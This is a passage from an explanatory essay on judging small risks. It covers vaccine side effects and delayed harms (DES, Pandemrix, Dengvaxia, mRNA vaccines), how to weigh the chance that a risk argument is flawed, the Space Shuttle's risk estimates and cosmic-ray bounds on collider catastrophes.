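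Later doses seem to carry less risk. Since 2025, American labels for these vaccines have listed about 8 cases of heart inflammation per million doses for people under 65, and 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24, in the week after a dose of the 2023–2024 version. These rates cannot be compared directly with Oster's because the age groups differ and most people who received the later version had already had earlier doses.

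Most patients with myocarditis after vaccination recover. If as many as 1 case in 100 were fatal, 27 cases per million would come to 0.27 micromorts, less than one day of the commute. On that assumption, Premise 1 still holds even though the trials missed a serious harm. But a 17-year-old deciding about a dose also needs to know about the non-fatal cases and the risk from Covid.

Toraih and colleagues (2026) addressed that last comparison in a study of about 4 million people aged 16 to 25. They grouped people by whether they had had the Pfizer vaccine, a Covid infection, both or neither, and followed them for six months, as The Logic of Science's *COVID vaccines are safer than COVID itself* (2026) explains. McCrear's *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk* (2026) reports that unvaccinated people who caught Covid had higher risks of myocarditis and death than vaccinated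 people who did not catch it.

Comparing the four groups is better than comparing everyone vaccinated with everyone unvaccinated, because both of those groups include people who were infected. But the study did not assign people to the four groups at random. If the medical records missed many mild infections, it overstates the danger of an average infection. The vaccinated group, by definition, included only people who avoided Covid, which no one can be sure of doing. The study is good evidence that infection is worse for the heart than vaccination, but it does not measure how much an extra dose would help a young man who has already had Covid twice.

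### Reports and causes

VAERS accepts every report, whether or not the vaccine caused the illness. Scott points out that most reported events have nothing to do with vaccination, and that the number of reports rises and falls with media attention. VAERS also doesn't count how many people got each vaccine, so researchers usually can't calculate a rate from it. A raw total can therefore be far too high, or too low if many cases go unreported.

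To establish whether a vaccine causes an illness, researchers need to know how many people had the vaccine, how often the illness occurs without it, and whether the rates with and without the vaccine differ by more than chance would explain. They can use the medical records of millions of patients, or compare the weeks just after each person's dose with other weeks in the same person's life. The second method prevents lasting differences between people who choose vaccination and people who don't from distorting the result.

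On October 8, 2026, the US health department announced new measures on vaccine injuries (HHS, 2026). Its head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* lists a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, an update of VAERS, a requirement that electronic health records capture such problems, and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting to VAERS. On November 4, CMS, which runs Medicare, announced that doctors could bill separately for time spent diagnosing, treating and counseling patients with adverse effects from vaccines.

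Scott welcomes an easier reporting system, but objects that the payments and the clinic collect claims that a vaccine caused an illness without checking them, so recorded injuries will rise even if real ones do not. Gorski (2026), in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)*, suspects that the clinic is a sham because the government announced no budget, structure or leadership for it.

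Scott's objection is right about the arithmetic. Suppose a harmless vaccine happens to precede 15 illnesses a year and doctors report a third of them. If they report two-thirds once they are paid to, the total rises from 5 to 10, and a graph of the reports would look as if injuries had doubled. More complete reporting could still be useful, and with RotaShield it might have revealed the excess sooner. But investigators would need to know how much the payments had changed reporting before they could compare new totals with old ones.

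Electronic records could be the most useful of these measures because they cover people who stayed well and people who had no vaccine, so they could supply the comparison that VAERS lacks. That depends on whether researchers get to use them to make this comparison. If the records only add more suspected injuries, they will have the same defect as VAERS reports.

### From past safety to future safety

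All of these estimates assume that the next people to have a vaccine will respond much as earlier recipients did. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what could justify an assumption like that. Logic alone can't, because a vaccine that has been harmless until today could start killing people tomorrow without any contradiction. Experience can't either, because the fact that the future has resembled the past so far is a reason to expect the Pattern to continue only if we already assume that the past is a guide to the future. Philosophers have proposed many answers to this problem of induction, but none has won general agreement.

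Hume's problem of induction applies to driving as much as to vaccines. The death rate on American roads in 2025 does not logically guarantee the rate in 2027. A person who refuses a vaccine solely because past safety proves nothing about the future should be just as doubtful about tomorrow's commute. Rejecting the comparison requires a specific reason to think that future doses, or the people who receive them, will differ from those in the record.

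In 1954 more than 400,000 American children received Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a trial that found it safe. The following April, soon after the government licensed it, children began to catch polio from the vaccine because one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had sold batches containing live virus. Offit, who wrote a history of the episode, puts the toll at about 200 people paralyzed and 10 dead. The trial results were sound, but they did not apply to Cutter's batches because the company had failed to reproduce the vaccine that was tested.

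The recipients can change too. Shortly after Britain began using the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, two people had allergic reactions to it. Freiberger and Thomas note that both had such serious allergies that they always carried an adrenaline injector. The trial had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, so its results fitted the claim that the vaccine rarely causes severe reactions no better than the claim that it rarely causes them in people like the volunteers. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that any set of observations fits many generalizations that disagree about the next case, and that we cannot tell from the observations alone which one to rely on.

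The choice between them usually depends on knowledge of how things work. Laplace used his own rule to calculate that if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds of its rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one, but he immediately added that they were far higher for anyone who understood why it rises. A similar understanding supports confidence in a vaccine. Factories test each batch for the fault that caused the Cutter disaster, the body breaks down the injected mRNA instead of storing it, and immune reactions to earlier vaccines mostly appeared within weeks. Someone who knows only that 20,000 people survived has little basis for an estimate much below Laplace's 50 micromorts, but these facts make one closer to 0.8 defensible, although an error in any of them would matter more than another 20,000 survivors.

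## Harms that appear years after exposure

The record of a new vaccine covers only the time since people received it. If a million people had a dose two months ago and all are well, the rule of three puts a low upper limit on harms that appear within two months, but their health so far gives no direct evidence about harms that take ten years to appear. The time between exposure and the appearance of harm is called latency. Driving has almost none, so NHTSA misses very few deaths by counting only those within 30 days of a crash. Premise 1 of the argument from driving may therefore compare a nearly complete count of harms with one that has barely begun.

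### Why more people cannot replace more time

Suppose that a product eventually harms a share *r* of its users, and that the harm always appears *L* years after the dose. If researchers follow *n* users for *T* years, the expected number of cases is

0, if *T* is less than *L*

*n* × *r*, if *T* is at least *L*

Suppose a product's harm takes five years to appear. A million people followed for two months will have no cases, whether the product harms nobody or one user in ten, so the absence of cases gives no reason to favor either possibility. Following a thousand people for six years would be far more informative, because a risk of 1 in 100 would produce about ten cases.

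Medical researchers often measure follow-up in person-years, the number of people multiplied by the years each was followed, which can hide how long each person was followed. A million people followed for two months make up about 167,000 person-years, and so do 16,700 people followed for ten years. The two groups are equally informative if the risk is the same in every month, but only the smaller group can reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

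Real delays vary from person to person, which makes large numbers more useful than the simple model suggests. If a share *F* of all the eventual cases appears before the study ends, the expected number of cases is *n* × *r* × *F*, and the upper bound after seeing none is

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *F*)

For a million people followed for two months, this gives:

| Share of cases that appear within two months | Upper bound on the eventual risk |
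|---|---|
| All | 3 in a million |
| Half | 6 in a million |
| 1 percent | 300 in a million |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 in a million |
| None | No bound |

A very large group can give early warning of a slow harm if a few people develop it unusually fast. But *F* is unknown for a harm that nobody has seen.

The Logic of Science's 2021 blog post *Future (“long-term”) side effects from COVID vaccines are extremely unlikely* correctly argues that how well we know a vaccine's short-term effects depends on how many people have received it, not on how old it is. It adds that demanding long-term studies is meaningless without justifying a particular length, because a harm could always appear just after a study ends. This is a fair challenge to someone who would never be satisfied, but four years of data do rule out harms that two months of data cannot. Someone who wants to wait should say what delay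 they fear and why.

### Late onset and late recognition

People may learn of a harm late for two reasons. Sometimes the illness itself begins long after the exposure, which is late onset. Sometimes it begins soon, but years pass before anyone diagnoses it or identifies the cause, which is late recognition. Better monitoring can shorten late recognition, whereas late onset can only be waited out. Five well-known cases differ in how much of each they involved:

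| Exposure and harm | From exposure to onset | Recognition of the cause | Size of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug DES in pregnancy; cancer in daughters | About 19 years, to diagnosis | Within about five years of the first cases in Boston | 1 in 1,000 daughters |
| Asbestos; mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen | Usually 20 to 50 years | Decades after heavy industrial use began | About 1 in 11 deaths among American insulation workers |
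| Beef from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"); variant CJD, a fatal brain disease | Probably ten years or more | About two years after the first symptoms | About 3 deaths per million Britons |
| Pandemrix, a flu vaccine; narcolepsy | About six weeks (median, Finnish children) | About eight months after doctors saw the first case | 1 in 16,000 children in Finland, 1 in 34,500 doses in England |
| Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine; severe dengue | From about two years after the first dose | About two years after the first warning in trial data | 2.4 times the usual risk in never-infected children aged 9 to 16 |

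American doctors gave DES, a synthetic estrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. The newborns looked normal, according to Herbst's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (2015). In the late 1960s, Herbst and other Boston doctors treated eight young women for a vaginal cancer that was rare even in old age. According to the summary *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, he and two colleagues looked for the cause by matching each patient with four other women born in the same hospital within five days of her and asking all the mothers about their pregnancies. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had.

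Chance is a very poor explanation for this. In seven of the groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken the drug. If DES made no difference, she would be the patient's mother one time in five, and the probability of that in all seven groups is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

Doctors noticed the cancer because young women almost never had it, but DES did other harm far more often. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* reports infertility in 33 percent of women exposed before birth and 15 percent of other women. That is about 180 extra cases of infertility per 1,000 exposed women, compared with one case of the cancer. Because infertility is common, no single case looked unusual.

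Researchers had known since the 1930s that estrogens could cause tumors in mice, but few people expected DES to harm the children of women who took it. It is also unclear how long the danger lasts. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, found signs of higher risk among women in their forties and sixties who were born when doctors prescribed DES to pregnant women. Their estimates are rough because they knew the women's birth years but not whose mothers had taken the drug.

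Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears long after exposure, and researchers were late to recognize the link. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases, nearly all in people who had worked with asbestos or lived near the mines in one part of South Africa. Doctors had known since the 1920s that the dust scarred the lungs, and its fibers stay in the body for decades, so there was good reason to expect lasting damage before anyone connected asbestos with this cancer.

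Vets identified BSE in British cattle in 1986, and in 1990 the government set up a unit to look for signs that it had spread to humans. When unusually young patients began to fall ill with variant CJD, the unit recognized the pattern quickly, and it announced the link to BSE in March 1996. By then most of the population had eaten British beef for years. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain. A survey of stored appendixes suggested that about 1 in 2,000 people carry the abnormal protein, and no one knows whether any of them will become ill.

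### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

Most of the delay in linking the vaccine Pandemrix to narcolepsy was in diagnosis, although narcolepsy is often cited as a delayed side effect. Finland began using Pandemrix against pandemic flu in October 2009. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) describes a seven-year-old boy who saw doctors at the end of that December because he had become extremely sleepy. The researchers later studied 50 vaccinated children with narcolepsy, whose symptoms began between 0 and 242 days after the dose. The paper gives the median as 42 days in one place and 38 in another. The suspected link became public in August 2010, long after Europe's vaccination campaigns had ended, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*.

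Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, used Finland's national records to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children and found that the vaccinated group developed narcolepsy at 12.7 times the rate. They note that doctors had never before reported narcolepsy after a vaccine, and that the European regulator had not asked countries to watch for it.

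In *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the vaccine's risk eight years after the campaign. An earlier English study had missed some cases because vaccinated children waited a median of 1.49 years between their first symptoms and a diagnosis. Including those cases raised the estimated risk from 1.9 to 2.9 per 100,000 doses. All of the extra risk was in the first year after vaccination, and the study found no sign of any in the next seven years. This is direct evidence that a vaccine can cause serious harm early without causing more cases years later.

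The harm was also hard to predict from the ingredients. Another pandemic flu vaccine, Arepanrix, contained the same immune-boosting additive, but *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*, an overview of earlier reviews, found no increase in narcolepsy among people who received it.

### Severe dengue after Dengvaxia

The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia is a clear case of late-onset harm. *Safety Overview of a Recombinant Live-Attenuated Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine* reports that vaccinated trial participants had a third of the placebo group's risk of hospitalization for dengue in the 25 months after the first dose, and less than a quarter of its risk of severe disease. A warning sign appeared in the third year, when Asian children vaccinated at ages two to five were 7.45 times as likely as the control group to be hospitalized for dengue, according to *Dengue vaccine* (2016). The interval around that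 figure ran from 1.15 to 314.

Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is more dangerous than the first. One explanation is that antibodies from the first infection attach to the new type without disabling it and help it enter cells, a process called antibody-dependent enhancement. Specialists suspected that the vaccine could act as a silent first infection in a child who had never had dengue, making the child's first real infection behave like a second one. The harm occurs only after a later mosquito bite infects the child, and the vaccine's early protection delays it further.

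The trial organizers had taken blood before vaccination from only some of the children, so they could not tell which of the others had already had dengue. Meanwhile, regulators licensed the vaccine for ages nine and up, and the Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in 2016. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced results from a new test that could use blood taken after vaccination to tell whether a child had been infected before it. The results showed that the vaccine protected children who had already had dengue and endangered those who had not.

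By then over 830,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assumed that 15 percent of these children, about 125,000, had never had dengue. On that assumption, the program would prevent about ten severe cases for each one it caused. That is a large benefit overall, but a parent whose child had never had dengue would have had good reason to refuse the vaccine.

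The size of the harm remains uncertain. The estimate of 2.4 times the usual risk has an interval from 0.47 to 12.56, which includes the possibility of no effect. In *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), American government advisers report that the relative risk of hospitalization for never-infected children was 0.77 in the first two years, rose to 2.64 in the third and then fell, again with wide intervals. The evidence is firmer for children under nine. *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines* (2026), a review, describes an increase in both hospitalization and severe disease in this group.

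### The six-week argument

In an interview in 2020, Paul Offit said that all the serious vaccine side effects he could think of had emerged within six weeks. American regulators were asking makers of Covid vaccines for two months of follow-up, so he thought that most worries about later harm could be set aside. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Serious harms from earlier vaccines appeared within about six weeks of a dose.
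2. The new vaccine resembles earlier ones in whatever made their harms appear early.
3. Studies that follow enough people for two months will detect any harm that appears within six weeks.
4. Such studies have found no serious harm beyond those already known.

So the vaccine is unlikely to have a serious harm that nobody has discovered.

The historical claim is nearly true, but three exceptions mean it should say "almost all" instead of "all". About half of the Finnish narcolepsy cases began more than six weeks after vaccination, and Dengvaxia's harm took two years or more to appear. The third exception is older. Some American children who received a killed-virus measles vaccine in the 1960s developed an unusual and severe form of measles when they caught the virus years later.

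The resemblance between vaccines has a biological explanation. In the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pediatricians Discuss Children’s Vaccines, the Immune System & Autoimmunity*, a conversation with Offit, the pediatrician Zachary Rubin says that side effects come from the body's immune response, which ends within four to six weeks. The Australian Academy of Science's *COVID-19 vaccines and their long-term safety* (2021) adds that the mRNA leaves the body within days, and gives a more cautious limit for serious effects, "at most in the first few months".

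If the body clears a substance quickly, there is good reason not to expect the kind of damage that asbestos causes by staying in tissue and irritating it. Quick clearance is weaker evidence against harm that works through a lasting change in the body. DES altered the daughters' tissues as they formed, and the daughters developed cancer long after the drug had left their bodies. Every successful vaccine also makes a lasting change, the immune memory that protects people, and with Dengvaxia that memory seems to have caused the harm.

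Detection is the weakest part of the argument. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 Finnish children with Pandemrix would have produced an average of 1.25 cases of narcolepsy. Even if a child had fallen ill within six weeks, the diagnosis would probably have come after a two-month trial ended.

A more general objection is that people are least likely to notice late harms. If so, a history in which nearly all known harms were early may partly reflect what doctors were able to see. Suppose the record contains 20 early harms and 2 late ones, and doctors recognize 80 percent of early harms but only 20 percent of late ones. The true numbers would then be 25 and 10, so late harms would make up 29 percent of the total rather than 9 percent. These figures are invented, but the record undoubtedly understates the share of harms that are late.

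The objection is weaker because researchers have looked for delayed harms. Danish researchers followed about 650,000 children for years and found no more autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who did not. Studies like this make it unlikely that the older childhood vaccines cause a large hidden harm. They are less able to rule out a small increase in a common disease, and researchers cannot do them for a vaccine that is only a few months old.

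By the six-week argument, undiscovered late harm is therefore unlikely, though the exceptions make it more likely than it would otherwise be. They also give researchers specific harms to check for, such as enhanced disease. It appears when vaccinated people are exposed to the virus, which happens soon to most of them in a pandemic. Hundreds of millions of people have caught Covid after an mRNA vaccine, and they have been less likely to die of it than unvaccinated people, which is strong evidence against enhanced disease from these vaccines.

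### Putting a number on an unseen harm

In 2020 and 2021, users of an internet forum asked what probability they should give to serious long-term side effects from the mRNA vaccines. Most replies listed possible mechanisms of harm instead of giving a probability. People went through the ingredients one at a time, and several named antibody-dependent enhancement as the main concern. One person worried about antibodies to polyethylene glycol, which is in the coating around the mRNA. Another thought the coating might carry mRNA into cells that the body can't easily replace.

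Such lists are useful, but they include only harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody had thought of narcolepsy before Pandemrix. They are also easy to get wrong. One user said that manufacturers grow the mRNA in human cells, and another explained that the usual process needs no human cells.

One user preferred to start from the record of new medical treatments but wasn't sure which treatments to count. Another said the vaccines had been in use for about four months, so waiting four more would double the record. A third replied that 225 million doses had already been given, and that if the method did harm in some new way, it would take years to find. Both are partly right under the fixed-delay model. Waiting four more months would help only with harms that take four to eight months to appear, roughly as long as the slowest Pandemrix cases took.

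An estimate can combine the record of other products with what people know about the mechanism. Start with the share of comparable vaccines that had a late harm, and turn it into odds by dividing by the share that did not. Then multiply:

odds of an unnoticed late harm = starting odds × mechanism factor × persistence factor × (1 − chance of having noticed it)

The mechanism factor is above 1 if a late harm is more plausible for this product than for the others, and below 1 if it is less plausible. The persistence factor is above 1 if the substance stays in the body longer than the others do, and below 1 if it clears sooner. The chance of having noticed the harm is the chance that cases have begun by now, multiplied by the chance that somebody would have linked them to the vaccine.

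One example is the mRNA Covid vaccines at the end of 2026, six years after mass vaccination began. Here, a "late harm" means a serious illness that affects at least 1 recipient in 50,000 and often begins more than six weeks after a dose.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparable vaccines with a late harm | 2% | 4% | 10% | Three known cases; the number of comparable vaccines is a judgment |
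| Mechanism factor | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | Judgment |
| Persistence factor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Judgment, given that mRNA breaks down within days |
| Chance that cases have begun | 98% | 90% | 70% | Judgment |
| Chance that someone would have made the link | 97% | 90% | 70% | Judgment |
| **Chance of an unnoticed late harm** | **0.015%** | **0.8%** | **10%** | Calculated |

In the middle column, the starting odds are 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.042. The chance of having noticed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so

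0.042 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.008

For someone deciding in the spring of 2021, when the chance that a delayed harm would already have been noticed was perhaps 20 percent, the same inputs give a probability of harm of about 3 percent. On these figures, that probability has since fallen by about three-quarters.

The persistence factor is 1 in the middle column because nearly all vaccines, including the three with late harms, leave the body quickly. Their record already reflects this, so lowering the odds again would count the same fact twice. The factor would matter much more in a comparison with drugs that people take every day.

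The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, too wide a range for a forecast. The range is also somewhat exaggerated, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. It is still informative, because the estimates are of the chance that a harm exists at all, and one person's risk is much smaller. If the harm were as common as narcolepsy after Pandemrix, about 1 in 20,000, the middle estimate would give each recipient a 0.4-in-a-million chance of being harmed.

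A pessimistic case combines the high estimate with a harm as common as the DES cancer, at 1 in 1,000, which gives a risk of about 100 in a million. Even if every case were fatal, this would equal the risk from about 16 months of the 30-mile commute. A harm that common would also be much easier to notice than assumed in the high column.

### Four years of deaths in France

*COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults* (Semenzato, Le Vu and colleagues, 2025) is the longest large study of deaths after mRNA vaccination. It used French national health records to compare 22.8 million people aged 18 to 59 who had a first mRNA dose between May and October 2021 with 5.9 million who were still unvaccinated on November 1. The median follow-up was 45 months. The main analysis left out the first six months because the unvaccinated group could include only people who had lived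 until November.

In that period 0.4 percent of the vaccinated and 0.6 percent of the unvaccinated died. The researchers weighted the vaccinated group to match the unvaccinated one in age, sex, region, poverty and dozens of illnesses. After this adjustment, the death rate was 25 percent lower among the vaccinated, a hazard ratio of 0.75.

Up to the end of 2023, there were 3,337 deaths per million among the unvaccinated and 2,505 among the vaccinated. The Covid vaccine can't be responsible for all of that difference, because deaths recorded as Covid account for only 67 of the 832 extra deaths per million. Vaccinated people also died less often from causes that no vaccine prevents. After adjustment, their death rate was 27 percent lower for drowning and 26 percent lower for transport crashes.

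This pattern suggests a healthy-vaccinee effect, in which people who choose vaccination already differ from those who don't. They may be more cautious, better off or more inclined to see a doctor. Before adjustment, 21 percent of the unvaccinated had state health cover for people on low incomes, compared with 9 percent of the vaccinated. Adjustment could not account for every related difference, because no database records them all. The timing of first doses also fits this explanation. On July 12, 2021, France announced that people would need a health pass to enter places such as restaurants. The hazard ratio was 0.69 for people who had their first dose before the announcement and 0.93 for those who had it afterward, many of whom were presumably reluctant.

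Semenzato and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing hospital admissions for injuries, which a vaccine should not influence. Correcting for the difference raised the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 or 0.83, depending on the kind of injury. Using fatal crashes instead would give a larger correction. The hazard ratio for all deaths up to the end of 2023 was 0.73, and dividing it by the 0.74 for transport crashes gives 0.99, or practically no difference. This calculation is crude because whatever makes people safer on the road may not protect them equally against cancer.

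In the opinion piece *Healthy vaccinee effect by study design*, Günther, Walach and colleagues (2026) compare both groups in Semenzato and colleagues' French study with the national death rate for the same ages, which was about 1.7 per 1,000 in 2022. The study's totals give roughly 1.7 deaths per 1,000 a year for the unvaccinated and 1.3 for the vaccinated, so the unvaccinated died at about the normal rate and the vaccinated were unusually healthy. One likely reason is that the study excluded anyone vaccinated before May 2021, when France was giving priority to people with serious illnesses. Günther and colleagues conclude that the study cannot show that vaccination cut deaths by a quarter. That is a reasonable criticism of people who cite it that way, but Semenzato and colleagues' main conclusion was the more modest one that vaccination had not raised mortality.

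The healthy-vaccinee effect could hide a small increase in deaths. About 4,300 in every million vaccinated people died during the main follow-up, so a harm that killed 43 in a million would change the hazard ratio by only about 1 percent. The researchers' own corrections changed it by much more than that. The study is strong evidence that the vaccine does not kill one person in a thousand within four years, but it cannot exclude a risk of 43 micromorts, about the same as seven months of the commute. It also counted only deaths, so narcolepsy, the best-documented delayed harm of a flu vaccine, would hardly have appeared in it.

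## Probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened

An estimate of a vaccine's hidden harms can start from the record of other vaccines, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. Any probability for it depends on an argument about how the world works, and that argument may be wrong. If Premise 1 is that the experiment is less dangerous than driving, it compares a count of real deaths with the conclusion of an argument.

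### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answered that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument is unsound is the model uncertainty. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

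P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report looks very solid, so that the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

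The correction can reverse a comparison with driving. One in a billion is the risk of driving about 160 yards, while one in a million is the risk of three days of the 30-mile commute. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. If the report's figure had been 1 in 100, the same doubts would barely have changed it.

One objection is that an error could just as well have made the report's figure too high, which is true of middling probabilities but not of a figure close to zero, because almost any other figure is higher. Another is that the method seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil, and it implies that the method matters only when there is a specific reason to think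 an action more dangerous than its alternative.

They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Where the two numbers could come from

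The chance of a flaw is the easier number to estimate, because there are records of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

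"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking separately for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because two pieces of software used different units, which was a failure of calculation.

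The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flaw removes a reason to think the experiment is safe, but does not make the experiment dangerous. The chance is then roughly what a well-informed person would have estimated without the report, and data on retractions and dosing errors don't help with that estimate.

The two numbers also depend on what counts as a flaw. If every slip counts, the chance of a flaw may be 1 in 10, but most slips don't change the conclusion, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw might be only 1 in 100,000. If only errors that invalidate the argument count, both chances might be 1 in 1,000. The product is one in a million either way. Multiplying the 1 in 10 chance of any slip by the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given an invalid argument would wrongly give 1 in 10,000.

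Some probabilities given for catastrophes have no argument behind them. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. The Los Alamos study found that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but it contains no such figure. When Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and said it was far too large.

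### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of this kind are rarely tested, but those for the Space Shuttle were. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, reported that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

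The managers' figure amounts to 10 micromorts for an astronaut, the same as a general anesthetic, and the engineers' figure to 10,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. But they did have a reference class. Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. He thought special care might reduce the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

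NASA flew the shuttle another 110 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost *Columbia* in 2003. These later flights alone are a fairer test of the estimates, because Feynman collected the estimates in response to the *Challenger* accident.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 110 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The engineers' figure fits the record far better than the managers', even though NASA redesigned the boosters after *Challenger* and the later flights were probably safer.

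A small doubt about the managers' argument would have been enough to correct most of their error. Suppose someone in 1985 thought it 90 percent likely to be sound and put the risk at 1 in 100 if it was not. The estimate would then have been

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

Damaged booster seals from earlier flights had also been a warning, but officials took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Ord and colleagues recommend using such lesser failures to test a model that predicts almost no disasters, since it usually also predicts how often smaller things go wrong, and those can be counted.

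The Shuttle is a well-known example because its accidents exposed the error in the official risk estimate. Low estimates that turn out to be right attract little attention, so this case doesn't show how often official estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

A collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light.

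The main empirical reply is the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983 against the fear of vacuum decay. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they would already have done so.

Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect match for collisions in a collider. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is nearly at rest, so the debris keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without harming it. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave debris that is almost stationary. Two groups of physicists tried to allow for this difference when they calculated upper bounds on the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's planned ten years. One group used the survival of the Moon and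 the other used the rate at which stars explode. The table shows each bound, the expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people if the true risk equalled that bound, and how far an American would have to drive to face the same personal risk.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths | Equivalent driving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 | 10 feet |
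| Moon, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 | 182 miles |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 909 miles |
| Stars, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 | 1.8 miles |
| Stars, slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 | 182 miles |

Both groups at first described their bounds as reassuring. According to Kent, the group that used the Moon wrote that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000, from an earlier version of its calculation, left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the statement after Kent objected. The other group wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But its main bound of 2 in 100 million applies to ten years, and 500 million years contain 50 million such periods. The bound therefore allows an average of one catastrophe in that time, so it does not support the claim of safety.

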